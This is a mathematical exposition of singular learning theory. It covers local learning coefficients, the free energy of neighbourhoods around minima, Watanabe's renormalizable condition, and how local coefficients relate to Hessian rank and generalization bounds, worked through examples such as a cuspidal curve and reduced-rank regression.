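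For the function K = (w1² − w2³)² from the previous section, a disc around a smooth point of the optimal set has coefficient ½ while its radius is too small to include the cusp, and 5/12 at every larger radius.

In general, the coefficient of a ball around w* is a step function of the radius. It never rises as the ball grows, and it falls when a minimiser with a lower threshold enters. As the previous section showed, it is constant below some positive radius. Muta and Imaizumi define the local value at w* as the limit of the ball coefficients as the radius goes to zero, and prove that this limit always exists.

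To derive the free energy of a ball, Lau and colleagues assume that λ(w*) ≤ λ(P) for every P in the ball with the same loss as w*, so that w* is "at least as degenerate as any nearby minimiser". This assumption restricts the size of the ball, not which minima the theory covers. Lin's lemma on shrinking neighbourhoods guarantees that a small enough ball has coefficient λ(w*). By the minimum rule, this coefficient is also the smallest threshold among the ball's minimisers, so none of them has a threshold below λ(w*) and the assumption holds. It can fail only for larger balls, such as a disc around a smooth point of the curve that also contains the cusp.

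The same argument shows that λ(P) can drop suddenly when P reaches a special point of the optimal set, as it does at the cusp, but cannot jump up there. If a sequence of points with λ at most c converges, then λ is also at most c at the limit.

How small the ball must be depends on the parameter, and for a trained network nobody knows how far away the nearest more degenerate minimiser is.

### How many samples the local value needs

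The coefficient is a limit, and with finite data the volume V(ε) may still be far from its limiting behaviour. With n samples, the marginal likelihood depends on V(ε) at ε of about 1/n, because the factor exp(−nK) suppresses the integrand where K is much larger than 1/n.

A point on the cuspidal curve at a small distance ρ from the cusp has coordinates of roughly w1 = ρ^(3/2) and w2 = ρ, and the other half of the curve passes through w1 = −ρ^(3/2) at the same height. At w2 = ρ, the condition K < ε means that w1² differs from ρ³ by less than √ε. If √ε is much smaller than ρ³, this gives two separate strips, one around each half of the curve, with widths of about √ε/ρ^(3/2). Their area is proportional to ε^(1/2), as it is near a smooth point. If √ε is larger than ρ³, the strips merge into one and the area is no longer proportional to ε^(1/2).

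The change occurs at ε = ρ^6, so the value ½ appears only when n is well above ρ^(−6). That threshold is about 1,400 samples for ρ = 0.3, a million for ρ = 0.1, and 10^12 for ρ = 0.01. For ρ = 0.1, the two strips just touch at n = 10^6, and at n = 10^8 each is about 0.003 wide with a gap of 0.06 between them.

With fewer samples, a small ball around the smooth point does not give 5/12 either. When w2³ is negligible compared with √ε, K is close to w1⁴, whose threshold is ¼. If ρ is very small, the volume inside a ball that excludes the cusp therefore shrinks like ε^(1/4) for n roughly between ρ^(−4) and ρ^(−6). No point of the curve has threshold ¼. This exponent appears because n is still too small to distinguish two halves of the curve.

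For a region around the cusp itself, the slope of log V against log ε is much closer to its limit. The part of the plane with w2 < 1 and K < ε has an area V of about 7.96 ε^(5/12) − 4 ε^(1/2). The slope is 0.401 at ε = 10^(−6) and 0.412 at ε = 10^(−12), and the limit is 0.417.

Lau and colleagues describe a related quantity for finite n, the "learning capacity", which Chen and co-workers proposed in 2023. Chen's group found that it levels off at very small and very large n, with a sharp transition in between.

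### One function, several local values

Parameters that compute the same function can have different local learning coefficients. Muta and Imaizumi work this out for reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one narrow hidden layer. The network maps a 3-component input x to a 10-component output UVx, where U is 10 × 2 and V is 2 × 3, so it has 26 parameters. The true map is a 10 × 3 matrix T with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. T has rank 1, so the network has one more hidden unit than necessary.

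They compare three exact solutions of UV = T, which differ in what the spare hidden unit does:

| Solution | Rank of U | Rank of V | Spare hidden unit | λ(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 2 | 1 | ignores the input | 7 |
| w_2 | 1 | 2 | does not affect the output | 21/2 |
| w_3 | 1 | 1 | ignores the input and does not affect the output | 7 |

One set of coordinates explains all three values. Let b be the 9 weights from the spare unit to outputs 2 to 10, and let d be its 2 weights from inputs 2 and 3. Setting the first row and the first column of UV equal to those of T imposes 12 independent conditions. If these conditions hold, the rest of UV is zero exactly when every product of an entry of b and an entry of d is zero. After a smooth change of coordinates, K therefore lies between constant multiples of

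s_1² + … + s_12² + |b|²|d|².

Lin proves that if K is the sum of two functions of separate variables, their thresholds add, and if K is their product, its threshold is the smaller of the two. The twelve squares contribute 12 · ½ = 6. The threshold of |b|² at b = 0 is 9/2, and that of |d|² at d = 0 is 1.

At w_1, d is zero and b is not, so the last term behaves like |d|² and λ = 6 + 1 = 7. At w_2, b is zero and d is not, so λ = 6 + 9/2 = 21/2. At w_3 both are zero, and the product rule gives λ = 6 + 1 = 7. Every ball around w_3 contains solutions like w_1, with d = 0 and b ≠ 0, and solutions like w_2, with b = 0 and d ≠ 0, so λ(w_3) cannot be larger than 7.

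Showing that 7 is also the global coefficient requires covering all the other solutions. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) does this with a general formula for linear networks of any depth. For these widths and a true map of rank 1, the formula gives λ = 7 with multiplicity 1, compared with 13 for a regular model with 26 parameters. If each layer also has bias terms, the coefficient rises by half the number of outputs, to 12. The hidden biases do not raise it further because the output biases can absorb their effect.

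Muta and Imaizumi's other example is a linear network with three weight matrices, layer widths 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a true function equal to zero. They consider three solutions, in each of which a different matrix is zero and the other two have full rank. Their formula gives λ = 1 if the output matrix is zero, 3/2 if the middle matrix is zero and 5/2 if the input matrix is zero. Later in the paper they print the first value as ½, which must be a slip, because Aoyagi's formula gives a global coefficient of 1 for this network and, by the minimum rule, no local value can be lower.

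Such solutions have the same empirical loss on every dataset, but the Bayesian posterior still distinguishes them. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study this for Turing machines, whose codes they place in a continuous space of noisy codes. Two machines can give the correct output on every input and still have different local coefficients. As n grows, the posterior mass near the code with the smaller coefficient grows relative to the mass near the other. In the regression example, the ratio of the mass near w_2 to the mass near w_1 falls like n^(−7/2).

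### Where the minimum sits

The rule does not determine which parameter attains the minimum, but symmetry sometimes does. Suppose that K is comparable to a sum of squares of homogeneous polynomials (polynomials whose terms all have the same degree), and let P be a zero of K. Scaling all parameters by t > 0 multiplies each polynomial by a power of t, so tP is also a zero and λ(tP) = λ(P). For small t, the point tP lies inside any given ball around the origin, so λ(0) ≤ λ(P). *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* uses a theorem of this kind, which Aoyagi published in 2013, to reduce the problem to the origin. The argument also applies to the three-matrix network with true function zero, so its global coefficient of 1 is also its local coefficient when all weights are zero.

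Lin proposes a criterion for the general case based on the order of K at a point, which is the lowest degree of any non-zero term in the Taylor series there. The order is 2 at a point with a non-zero Hessian and higher at flatter points. Lin groups the points of W into connected sets on which the pair (λ(P), m(P)) is constant and conjectures that, for a positive prior, the order is also constant on each set. According to Lin, this would imply that the smallest threshold occurs at a point of highest order.

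The function K = w1² w2⁴ is a counterexample to the conjecture. The pair is (¼, 1) at every point of the line w2 = 0, including the origin, but the order is 4 along the rest of the line and 6 at the origin. The implied criterion also fails for a normal model with variance 1 and mean (x² + y² + z²)(x − 1) when the true mean is 0. Here K is half the square of the model's mean. At the origin the order is 4 and the threshold is ¾. On the plane x = 1 the order is only 2, yet the threshold is ½, which is the minimum.

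For a model with d parameters, the order k gives the bounds 1/k ≤ λ(P) ≤ d/k. The upper bound holds because K is at most a constant times |w − P|^k near P, so K < ε on a ball with radius of order ε^(1/k) and volume of order ε^(d/k). For the lower bound, there is a direction in which the k-th derivative of K at P is not zero. On every nearby line in this direction, K < ε only on a set of length at most a constant times ε^(1/k). A high order therefore allows a low threshold but does not guarantee one. At the cusp the order is 4, and the threshold 5/12 lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

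Without a criterion for the location, the minimum rule is still useful as a source of upper bounds. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, points out that any single optimal parameter P gives λ ≤ λ(P), while the exact coefficient requires λ(P) at all of them. The paper supplies a formula for such bounds. Suppose that r of the d parameters change the log-likelihood to first order at P and that the other d − r have an effect only from order q on. If these leading effects are linearly independent in every direction, then

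λ(P) = ½ (r + (d − r)/q).

Each of the r parameters counts fully, and each of the others counts as 1/q of a parameter. This version applies only when P is an isolated optimal parameter. Kurumadani's other paper, on non-singular points, extends it to points where the optimal set is smooth, with d replaced by the number of directions that leave the set.

Kurumadani applies the second version to mixtures of H binomial distributions when the true distribution is a mixture of H_0 binomials. If H_0 is at most H and at most half the number of trials, then λ ≤ (3H_0 + H − 2)/4. For H = 10 and H_0 = 1, the bound is 11/4, whereas half the number of parameters is 19/2.

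The bound is again ¾ for the two-component mixture of the previous section, where the true success probability is ½, and one can check every optimal parameter. Let τ be the weight of the second component, θ1 and θ2 the deviations of the two success probabilities from ½, and a = (1 − τ)θ1 + τθ2 the average deviation. Unless τ is close to 1, K lies between constant multiples of a² + τ²θ2⁴ near the optimal set. When τ is close to 1, the same holds with the components exchanged.

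- Where θ2 = 0 and τ > 0, K behaves like a² + θ2⁴, so the threshold is ½ + ¼ = ¾.
- Where τ = 0 and θ2 ≠ 0, it behaves like a² + τ², so the threshold is 1.
- Where τ = 0 and θ2 = 0, the two lines meet and the threshold is ½ + ¼ = ¾.

The global coefficient is therefore exactly ¾, the same value that the non-singular points give. On the cuspidal curve, every non-singular point gives ½, but the global coefficient is 5/12. Non-singular points lie arbitrarily close to every singular point, and the threshold cannot jump up in the limit, so the coefficient at a singular point is at most the coefficient at nearby non-singular points. Non-singular points can therefore give only an upper bound. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) starts from this limitation of Kurumadani's formula and derives bounds for networks with one hidden layer.

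The minimum rule also explains Graziani's result that λ need not change where the set of computable functions crosses itself. Such a crossing is called a node, and two one-parameter models show how it differs from a cusp. In both, the data are points in the plane with Gaussian noise around a mean that depends on the parameter t, and the true mean is the origin.

If the mean is (t² − 1, t³ − t), it traces a curve that crosses itself at the origin, which it passes through at t = 1 and t = −1. Then K = ½(t² − 1)²(1 + t²), which is quadratic near each of these two zeros. Both local thresholds are ½, so λ = ½, the same as at an ordinary point of the curve. If the mean is (t², t³), it traces a cusp with its tip at t = 0. Then K = ½(t⁴ + t⁶) and λ = ¼.

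At the node, the volumes near the two values of t add, which changes the constant in front of ε^(1/2) but not the exponent. At the cusp, the derivative of the mean vanishes, which can be seen from the single parameter t = 0.

For networks with power activations, Graziani studies the singularities that arise even though none of the corresponding weight settings reduces to a smaller network. Each is a node, a cusp or a point that weights approach only by growing without bound. A bounded parameter space rules out the third kind, and of the other two, only cusps can lower λ.

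A network with one hidden layer has no cusps of this kind if it has at most as many hidden units as inputs, at least as many hidden units as outputs, and an activation power of 3 or more. Deeper networks have none if all layers use the same sufficiently large power, and the required power grows with width and depth. Applied to a single hidden layer of two units, this second criterion requires a power above 18. In both cases, for every function that no smaller network can compute, λ is half the number of weights that remain after removing the rescaling symmetries.

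The difficulty that Kurumadani describes returns in other cases. Graziani describes a family of architectures with a singular function for which three suitable weight settings are known, two of them real. A real setting proves that λ is at most the ordinary value. Whether λ equals that value depends on all the real weight settings that compute the function, and nobody has determined them.

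## The free energy of a neighbourhood around a minimum

The minimum rule gives a coefficient to every small ball around a parameter w*. This coefficient is geometric because it depends only on how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks. To be a learning coefficient, it must also be the coefficient of log n in the free energy of the ball, which requires stronger assumptions.

### The ball as a model of its own

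Let B again be a closed ball around a local minimum w* in which no parameter has a lower loss. Lau and colleagues treat B as the entire parameter space of a smaller model, with the same true distribution and the restricted prior φ/V. They call this model, distribution and prior the local triplet. The triplet's learning coefficient is the coefficient of the ball, which equals λ(w*) when the ball is small enough.

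The free energy of the ball is

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

Replacing φ with φ/V adds the constant log V, and both versions have a use. With φ/V, the free energy is the total log loss of a learner who knew from the start that the parameter lies in B. With φ, it measures posterior mass, because the posterior probability of B is exp(−F_n(B)) divided by the marginal likelihood. In either version,

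F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

### What each assumption is for

One parameter is enough to see where the term λ(w*) log n comes from. Take the normal model with variance 1 and mean w^k, let the true mean be 0, and let w* = 0. The log-likelihood ratio for a sample x is

f(x, w) = log [p(x|0) / p(x|w)] = w^(2k)/2 − x·w^k.

Its sum over n samples is n·w^(2k)/2 − √n·w^k·ξ, where ξ, the sum of the samples divided by √n, is a standard normal variable for every n. Substituting w = n^(−1/(2k)) s turns this sum into s^(2k)/2 − s^k·ξ, which does not contain n, and replaces dw with n^(−1/(2k)) ds. The integral over the ball is therefore n^(−1/(2k)) times a random factor whose distribution converges as n grows. The negative logarithm of the integral is (1/(2k)) log n plus a bounded random term.

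The general proof, which Lau and colleagues borrow from Watanabe's 2009 book, carries out the same rescaling in the coordinates of a resolution. It first factors exp(−nL_n(w*)) out of the integral. The remaining integrand depends on the sum of f(X_i, w), where f now compares w with w*. The mean of f is L(w) − L(w*), which is never negative because w* has the lowest loss in the ball. Hironaka's theorem therefore gives coordinates u in which the mean is a product of even powers, written u^(2k). At a saddle point the mean also takes negative values, so this step fails.

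Hironaka's theorem requires f to be analytic in w. A network with ReLU units does not meet this requirement in general, because its output has a kink. Lau and colleagues stress that the standard assumptions are sufficient but often not necessary. As with any local threshold, the prior should also be positive at w*, and w* should lie in the interior of W.

So far only the average of f has played a part, while the free energy contains a sum over actual samples. Relatively finite variance controls the difference. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes this condition, for parameters near the optimal set and some constant c > 0, as

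E[f(X, w)] ≥ c · E[f(X, w)²].

In the resolved coordinates the left side is u^(2k), so the mean square of f is at most u^(2k)/c. An analytic function that small must contain the factor u^k, which gives f = u^k·a(x, u) with a analytic. The sum over the samples is then

n·u^(2k) − √n·u^k·ξ_n(u),

where ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. With t = n·u^(2k), the sum is t − √t·ξ_n. Parameters with t of order 1 supply most of the integral, and there the noise is of order 1 too. It can therefore change the bounded term of the free energy but not the coefficient of log n. The volume of the region where t is of order 1 shrinks like n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), which supplies the other two terms.

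### A minimum that is not the best one

This argument uses only the differences K(w) − K(w*) for w in the ball. The local coefficient therefore exists at any local minimum, however large K(w*) is.

For example, take a normal model with variance 1 and mean 1 + w⁴ − w⁵, with w between −1 and 1.5, and let the true mean be 0. The model matches the true distribution at w ≈ 1.325, where its mean is 0. K is approximately quadratic near this point, so the local coefficient is ½. K has another local minimum at w = 0, where K = ½. Near it, K(w) − ½ is close to w⁴, so the local coefficient is ¼.

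Only optimal parameters contribute poles to the global zeta function, so the global coefficient is ½ even though a smaller local value exists. The posterior also concentrates near the optimal parameters as n grows. If ΔL is the gap in population loss between two minima, the ratio of the posterior mass near the worse one to the mass near the better one is roughly exp(−nΔL), times a power of n that depends on the two local coefficients. In the example this ratio is of order n^(1/4)·exp(−n/2), which is below 10^(−20) at n = 100.

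However, the exponential outweighs the power of n only in the limit of large n. At realistic sample sizes, a minimum with slightly higher loss but a much smaller local learning coefficient can hold nearly all the posterior mass.

### Competition between two neighbourhoods

Let P be the better minimum and Q the simpler one. Suppose that the loss at Q is higher by 0.001 and its local coefficient is lower by 10. Leaving out the bounded and log log terms and replacing L_n with L,

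F_n(Q) − F_n(P) = 0.001n − 10 log n.

The units are nats, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of e ≈ 2.7 in posterior mass.

| Samples n | Cost of the higher loss at Q | Saving from the lower coefficient | Lead of Q in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | 82.1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | 15.1 |
| 117,000 | 117 | 116.7 | −0.3 |
| 150,000 | 150 | 119.2 | −30.8 |

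The two sides are equal when n/log n = 10,000, at about 117,000 samples. Near this point the difference between them changes by about 0.0009 nats per sample, so the posterior odds shift abruptly, from 100 to 1 in favour of Q to 100 to 1 in favour of P within about 10,000 samples.

A constant difference between the two free energies, such as one caused by a denser prior near P, shifts the crossing at 117,000 samples by about 1,100 samples per nat. Without such a constant, Q leads by at most 82.1 nats, so if the constant favours P by more than that, Q never holds most of the mass.

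The crossing also depends on the sample, because the free energy contains L_n instead of L. If P reproduces the truth and the two distributions are close, the log-likelihood ratio between them has a variance of about twice its mean, or 0.002 per sample. Over 117,000 samples, its sum has a standard deviation of about 15 nats, which moves the crossing by some 17,000 samples from one dataset to the next. If no parameter reproduces the truth, the variance need not be related to the gap in loss. A variance of 0.1 per sample would give a standard deviation of 108 nats over the same number of samples, and the crossing could happen at almost any sample size.

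Lau and colleagues trace the idea of a local free energy to Section 7.6 of Watanabe's 2009 book, which uses it to describe phase transitions, the sudden moves of the posterior from one region to another. In the 2024 review, Watanabe gives a short derivation. Split the prior into N pieces, one for each region, as in the proof of the minimum rule. The marginal likelihood is then the sum of N local ones, so it lies between the largest of them and N times the largest. Taking logarithms,

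min F_k − log N ≤ F_n ≤ min F_k,

where F_k is the free energy of the k-th piece. Up to a constant, the free energy of the whole model is therefore that of its best region.

The review then writes F_k as nL(w_k) + λ_k log n with an error of order log log n, where w_k is the best parameter in the region. This formula holds for the average of F_k over datasets. For a single dataset, it should contain L_n instead of L, because nL_n(w_k) differs from nL(w_k) by an amount of order √n, much larger than the stated error.

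Watanabe adds that the region with the lowest free energy is not always the one that predicts best. In the example, the expected loss on the next sample is about L + λ/n in each region, so Q predicts better only until n = 10,000, when 10/n falls to 0.001. The free energy is a running total of prediction losses, so Q's advantage in free energy is largest at that point and takes another 107,000 samples to disappear. During that time the posterior stays near Q although P would predict better. Watanabe also warns that these jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

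*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) tests this picture in a small network that must store many input features in two hidden dimensions. The posterior concentrates on weights that form regular polygons. The paper derives the exact local learning coefficients for the polygons that appear most often in posterior samples. These coefficients, together with the losses, correctly predict which polygons dominate and when one takes over from another. Few other networks allow such a test, because it requires exact coefficients for the competing regions.

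Varying an inverse temperature β, which multiplies the log-likelihood, can also trigger a jump. The exponent becomes −nβL_n(w), so apart from the noise only the product nβ matters. With β = ½, the crossing between P and Q moves to about 233,000 samples. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, varied β in a Gaussian mixture, a reduced-rank regression and an overparameterized neural network. In all three, the posterior reorganised within a narrow range of β, where the fluctuations of the measured quantities peaked. Watanabe mentions a similar effect in mixture models, triggered by a parameter of the prior on the mixture weights.

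### Equally good distributions that differ

Relatively finite variance fails whenever two equally good parameters give different distributions, because the log-likelihood ratio between them has mean zero and a positive mean square.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, worked out how the free energy behaves asymptotically when there are finitely many best distributions. Their example is a single sigmoid unit σ(ax + b), with inputs spread evenly between −2 and 2 and a true function shaped like a symmetric trapezoid. A sigmoid only rises or only falls, so it can match just one side of the trapezoid. The best parameters are (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71), whose functions are mirror images of each other.

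Near each of these two parameters the loss is a quadratic bowl, so the local expansion holds in a small ball around either one, with λ = 1. The free energy of the whole space follows a different law. Every dataset happens to fit one mirror image better than the other, by an amount of order √n in nL_n, and the posterior concentrates there. On average over datasets,

E[F_n] = nL(w_0) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

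For two best distributions, μ is the square root of v/(2π), where v is the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between them. The number λ̂ is an average of the local coefficients, weighted by the probability that each distribution fits the sample best, so the minimum rule no longer gives the coefficient of log n. If two equally good minima have coefficients 1 and 3 and each fits the sample better half the time, λ̂ is 2, whereas the largest pole of the zeta function gives 1.

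Nagayasu and Watanabe simulated between 10,000 and 60,000 datasets at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 600. The gap between the simulated free energy and the formula without its constant term was about the same at every sample size, as the theory requires.

A continuum of best distributions causes worse trouble, because then the local expansion can fail in every ball. Let the model be a normal distribution in the plane with identity covariance and mean

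(1 + s²)(cos θ, sin θ),

and let the true mean be the origin. K is half the squared length of the mean, so K − ½ = s² + s⁴/2. The best parameters are those with s = 0, whose means form the unit circle. The geometry is as simple as possible, and λ(P) = ½ with multiplicity 1 at every optimal P.

The empirical loss, however, tells the angles apart. Write √n times the sample mean as a vector of length R in direction α. On the circle,

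nL_n(θ) = constant − √n·R·cos(θ − α).

The average of R is about 1.25. With 10,000 samples, nL_n therefore varies by about 250 nats around the circle, while ½ log n is 4.6.

Using a smaller ball does not help if its radius stays fixed as n grows. With a million samples and a ball of radius 0.1 around the point w* with s = 0 and θ = 0, nL_n falls along the circle on one side of w* and is on average about 80 nats lower at the edge of the ball than at w*. The posterior in the ball concentrates near that edge. The ratio (F_n(B) − nL_n(w*)) / log n should approach ½, but here it is usually negative and goes to minus infinity as n grows. To keep the drop in nL_n bounded, the radius would have to shrink like 1/√n.

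Integrating over the whole circle gives a free energy of nL_n at the best-fitting angle plus ¾ log n, and the posterior mass gathers in an arc around α whose width is of order n^(−1/4). Even after we allow for the term of order √n, the coefficient of log n is ¾ instead of the ½ that the zeta function gives. The zeta function and the volume law still describe K correctly in this model, but they no longer determine the free energy.

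### The renormalizable condition

In a conference paper from 2000, Watanabe had stated that singularities lower the free energy even when the truth lies outside the model. A decade later Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, identified a condition under which the usual laws carry over to such truths. Let p_0 be the best distribution in the model, which the paper assumes to be unique, and let L_0 be its loss. The problem is renormalizable if there is a constant A > 0 such that

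L(w) − L_0 ≥ A · D(p_0‖p_w)

whenever p_w is close to p_0, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p_0 to p_w. In words, the loss has to rise at least in proportion to how far the distribution moves away from the best one. Close to p_0, D is about half the mean square of f, so the condition implies relatively finite variance. The name comes from physics, where a system is renormalizable if some rescaling reveals a universal law. Here the rescaling is t = n·u^(2k).

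If the model can represent the truth, then p_0 is the truth, both sides are equal and A = 1 works. The condition also holds when there is a single best parameter with a positive definite Hessian. If the truth is singular and unrealizable, the condition may or may not hold. Redundant parameters alone do not violate it, since moving along them changes neither side of the inequality. It can fail when there are directions in which the distribution changes while the loss stays nearly flat.

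Watanabe's counterexample has only one best parameter. The truth is again the standard normal distribution in the plane, and the model has identity covariance and mean (a, √(1 − a² + a⁴)). The squared length of the mean is 1 + a⁴, so L(a) − L_0 = a⁴/2, which would give λ = ¼. But near a = 0 the mean moves sideways by about a, so D is about a²/2. For any constant A > 0, a⁴/2 is therefore less than A·a²/2 when a is nonzero and small enough.

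The sum of log-likelihood ratios is, to leading order, n·a⁴/2 − √n·a·ξ, with ξ standard normal. Its minimum is of order −n^(1/3) and occurs at a value of a of order n^(−1/6). For a million samples, this lowers the free energy by roughly 50 nats on average, while ¼ log n is 3.5. Watanabe found that the prediction errors in this model approach their limits at the rate n^(−2/3), rather than the 1/n of the universal law.

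The same calculation works for a family of curves that has the circle as its limiting case. In this family a^(2k) replaces a⁴, so the squared length of the mean is 1 + a^(2k). The zeta function gives a supposed coefficient of 1/(2k), and the sampling noise contributes a term of order n^((k−1)/(2k−1)) to the free energy. This term is bounded for k = 1, where the minimum is regular. It grows like n^(1/3) for k = 2 and like n^(2/5) for k = 3, and the exponent approaches ½ as the curve approaches the circle. The supposed coefficient therefore describes the free energy less well as the loss becomes flatter and the coefficient smaller.

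The condition applies to the local triplet, whose best distribution is the one at w*. If w* is not a global minimum, no parameter in its ball reproduces the truth, even if a parameter elsewhere does. Changing the radius in the circle example from 1 + s² to 1 + s² − s³, with s between −1 and 1.5, puts the truth in the model at s ≈ 1.47. But the circle s = 0 still consists of local minima, and the local expansion fails there as before. Realizability therefore guarantees the condition only at parameters that reproduce the truth, and at any other singular minimum the condition must be checked separately.

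In regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, one such argument uses convexity. Suppose that the functions the model can compute form a convex set, which means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Let g be the true function, h_0 the best function in the set and h any other. The angle at h_0 between the directions to g and to h is then at least 90 degrees, so

‖g − h‖² ≥ ‖g − h_0‖² + ‖h − h_0‖².

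Halving this gives the renormalizable condition with A = 1. So a linear network whose hidden layers are wide enough for it to compute every linear map satisfies the condition at its best parameters, even if the true function is not linear.

A narrow hidden layer destroys convexity, and the best functions can again form a circle. An example is a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the true output is the input plus noise of variance 1. The network can pass on only one direction of the input, and every direction gives the same lowest loss. Its best functions are the projections onto a line through the origin at any angle θ, and different lines give different distributions.

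An exact tie like this is rare, but a near tie has similar effects at finite n. If the true map multiplies the second input by 0.99, the best angle is unique and the condition holds. The loss rises by only about 0.01θ² as the line turns away from the best angle by θ, while the noise in nL_n is about √(3n)·θ. With n samples, the best-fitting angle differs from the true one by about 87/√n radians, so reducing the error to 0.3 radians takes roughly 80,000 samples.

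## What a local value says about complexity and generalization

Under the assumptions of the last section, a Bayesian learner who averages over a small ball around w* has an expected loss of about L(w*) + λ(w*)/n on the next sample. Training a network instead produces a single parameter, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lowers the loss on one small random batch of data after another. The Bayesian result does not establish whether λ(w*) predicts how well that parameter does.

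### One parameter instead of an average

In the normal model with variance 1 and mean w³, when the true mean is 0, the local coefficient at w = 0 is ⅙, so a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior on w has a generalization error of about 1/(6n). At the parameter with the lowest empirical loss, w³ equals the sample mean. That parameter's divergence from the truth is half the squared sample mean, which averages 1/(2n), about three times the Bayesian error.

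If the mean itself were the parameter, the best fit would be the same distribution with the same error, but λ would be ½. The best fit depends only on which distributions the model contains, but λ also depends on how much parameter volume corresponds to each one. In a regular model, both errors are d/(2n) to leading order.

SGD is neither an exact minimiser nor a Bayesian sampler, so this example does not settle what happens in practice. Lau and colleagues write that λ's role in a learner's preferences is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD. They say it is unknown whether the link with generalization holds outside the Bayesian setting. Even for a Bayesian learner, λ/n is an asymptotic result. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the theory is exact for large enough n, but its error for high-dimensional networks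 at realistic n could be very large.

### The rank of the Hessian

One result about λ involves no learner at all. Muta and Imaizumi prove that at any local minimum w* of an analytic population loss,

rank of the Hessian at w* ≤ 2λ(w*).

The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards, and earlier work used it as an effective dimension. The theorem assumes neither realizability nor relatively finite variance.

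The proof separates the curved directions from the flat ones. Let r be the rank, let u stand for the r curved directions and v for the other d − r. For each v near its value at w*, the loss has a single lowest point in u nearby, and a shift of coordinates moves that point to u = 0. Measured from there, the loss rises like a positive definite quadratic form in u whose coefficients vary smoothly. One more change of coordinates turns this form into a plain sum of squares, so that

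L − L(w*) = |u|² + g(v).

The function g is never negative, and its value, gradient and second derivatives are all zero at w*. These coordinate changes do not alter the threshold. Dropping g leaves |u|², which is no larger than the original function, so this cannot raise the threshold. The threshold of |u|² is r/2, so λ(w*) is at least r/2.

Lin's rule for sums of functions in separate variables also gives the size of the gap, because it shows that λ(w*) equals r/2 plus the threshold of g. The gap is zero only if g is zero throughout a neighbourhood. In that case the nearby minimisers form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves it. Otherwise, part of λ(w*) cannot be computed from the Hessian.

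Both cases occur among the exact solutions of the reduced-rank regression from the section on the minimum rule. At w_1 the rank is 14 and λ is 7, which is half the rank. At w_3, where the spare hidden unit is disconnected from both the inputs and the outputs, λ is also 7 but the rank is 12, so λ is greater than half the rank.

The theorem gives a second reason to think the ½ printed for the three-matrix linear network is a mistake. The Hessian has rank 2 at that solution, so λ must be at least 1.

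For larger networks they suggest using the inequality in the other direction, to bound the rank of the Hessian above by 2λ. The computed Hessian of a network typically has many tiny positive eigenvalues, so its rank is hard to determine. The bound would show how many eigenvalues to keep.

They tried this on small networks with three inputs, one output, a true function equal to zero and GELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. The networks had either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. For each network they built five parameters that compute the zero function, by giving some units of the last hidden layer zero incoming weights and the others zero outgoing weights. They then estimated λ by sampling and found that 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations. The theorem's guarantee does not cover estimates of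 λ, however, and which eigenvalues count as large is a matter of judgement.

With ReLU in place of GELU, the results did not clearly support the inequality. The loss of a ReLU network is not analytic in general, so the theorem does not apply.

### A bound near the best parameters

Muta and Imaizumi's second theorem concerns prediction by a single parameter. It uses covering numbers, a standard tool for bounding how far the population loss can exceed the empirical loss. Each parameter w defines a function that maps each data point to its loss under w. The covering number of this family of functions at scale τ is the smallest number of them needed so that every function in the family is within τ of at least one. When the covering number is small, the family has few substantially different functions, so it is less likely that one of them will by chance have an empirical loss far below its population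 loss.

The theorem requires a realizable truth and a bound on the noise in the gradient, which the negative log-likelihood satisfies automatically. Take the parameters within a small distance δ of a global minimum w_0. For every scale τ above Cδ², their covering number is at most

(1 + 2M/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ(w_0)),

where C and M are constants that depend on the model. Classical bounds have d, the number of parameters, in the exponent.

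The proof again splits the directions at w_0 into r curved ones and the remaining flat ones. The loss of a data point changes at a rate of at most M along the curved directions. The noise condition forces the gradient along the flat directions to vanish for every data point, not just on average, so moving in a flat direction changes the losses only by order δ². It is therefore enough to cover an r-dimensional ball and include the changes along the flat directions in the Cδ² term.

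This argument yields the exponent r, the rank of the Hessian. Muta and Imaizumi then replace r with 2λ(w_0), which is never smaller than r by the first theorem. The bound in terms of λ is therefore a weakened form of the bound in terms of the rank, and the part of λ that goes beyond the Hessian does not improve it. At w_3 in the regression example, the exponent is 12 in the proof and 14 in the theorem.

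A bound on the population loss follows. If the loss of a data point never exceeds H near w_0, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2H²)), every w within δ of w_0 satisfies

L(w) ≤ L_n(w) + 96·√(2λ(w_0)MH/n) + Cδ² + η.

The inequality holds for all these parameters at once, so it covers a trained parameter that depends on the data, if training ends within δ of w_0. Unlike the λ/n law, it applies at every n and to any training method.

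The bound is numerically much weaker than the λ/n law. The construction makes M at least 1. With M = H = 1 and λ = 7, the square-root term drops below 1, the largest possible loss, only after 129,000 samples, when λ/n is about 0.00005.

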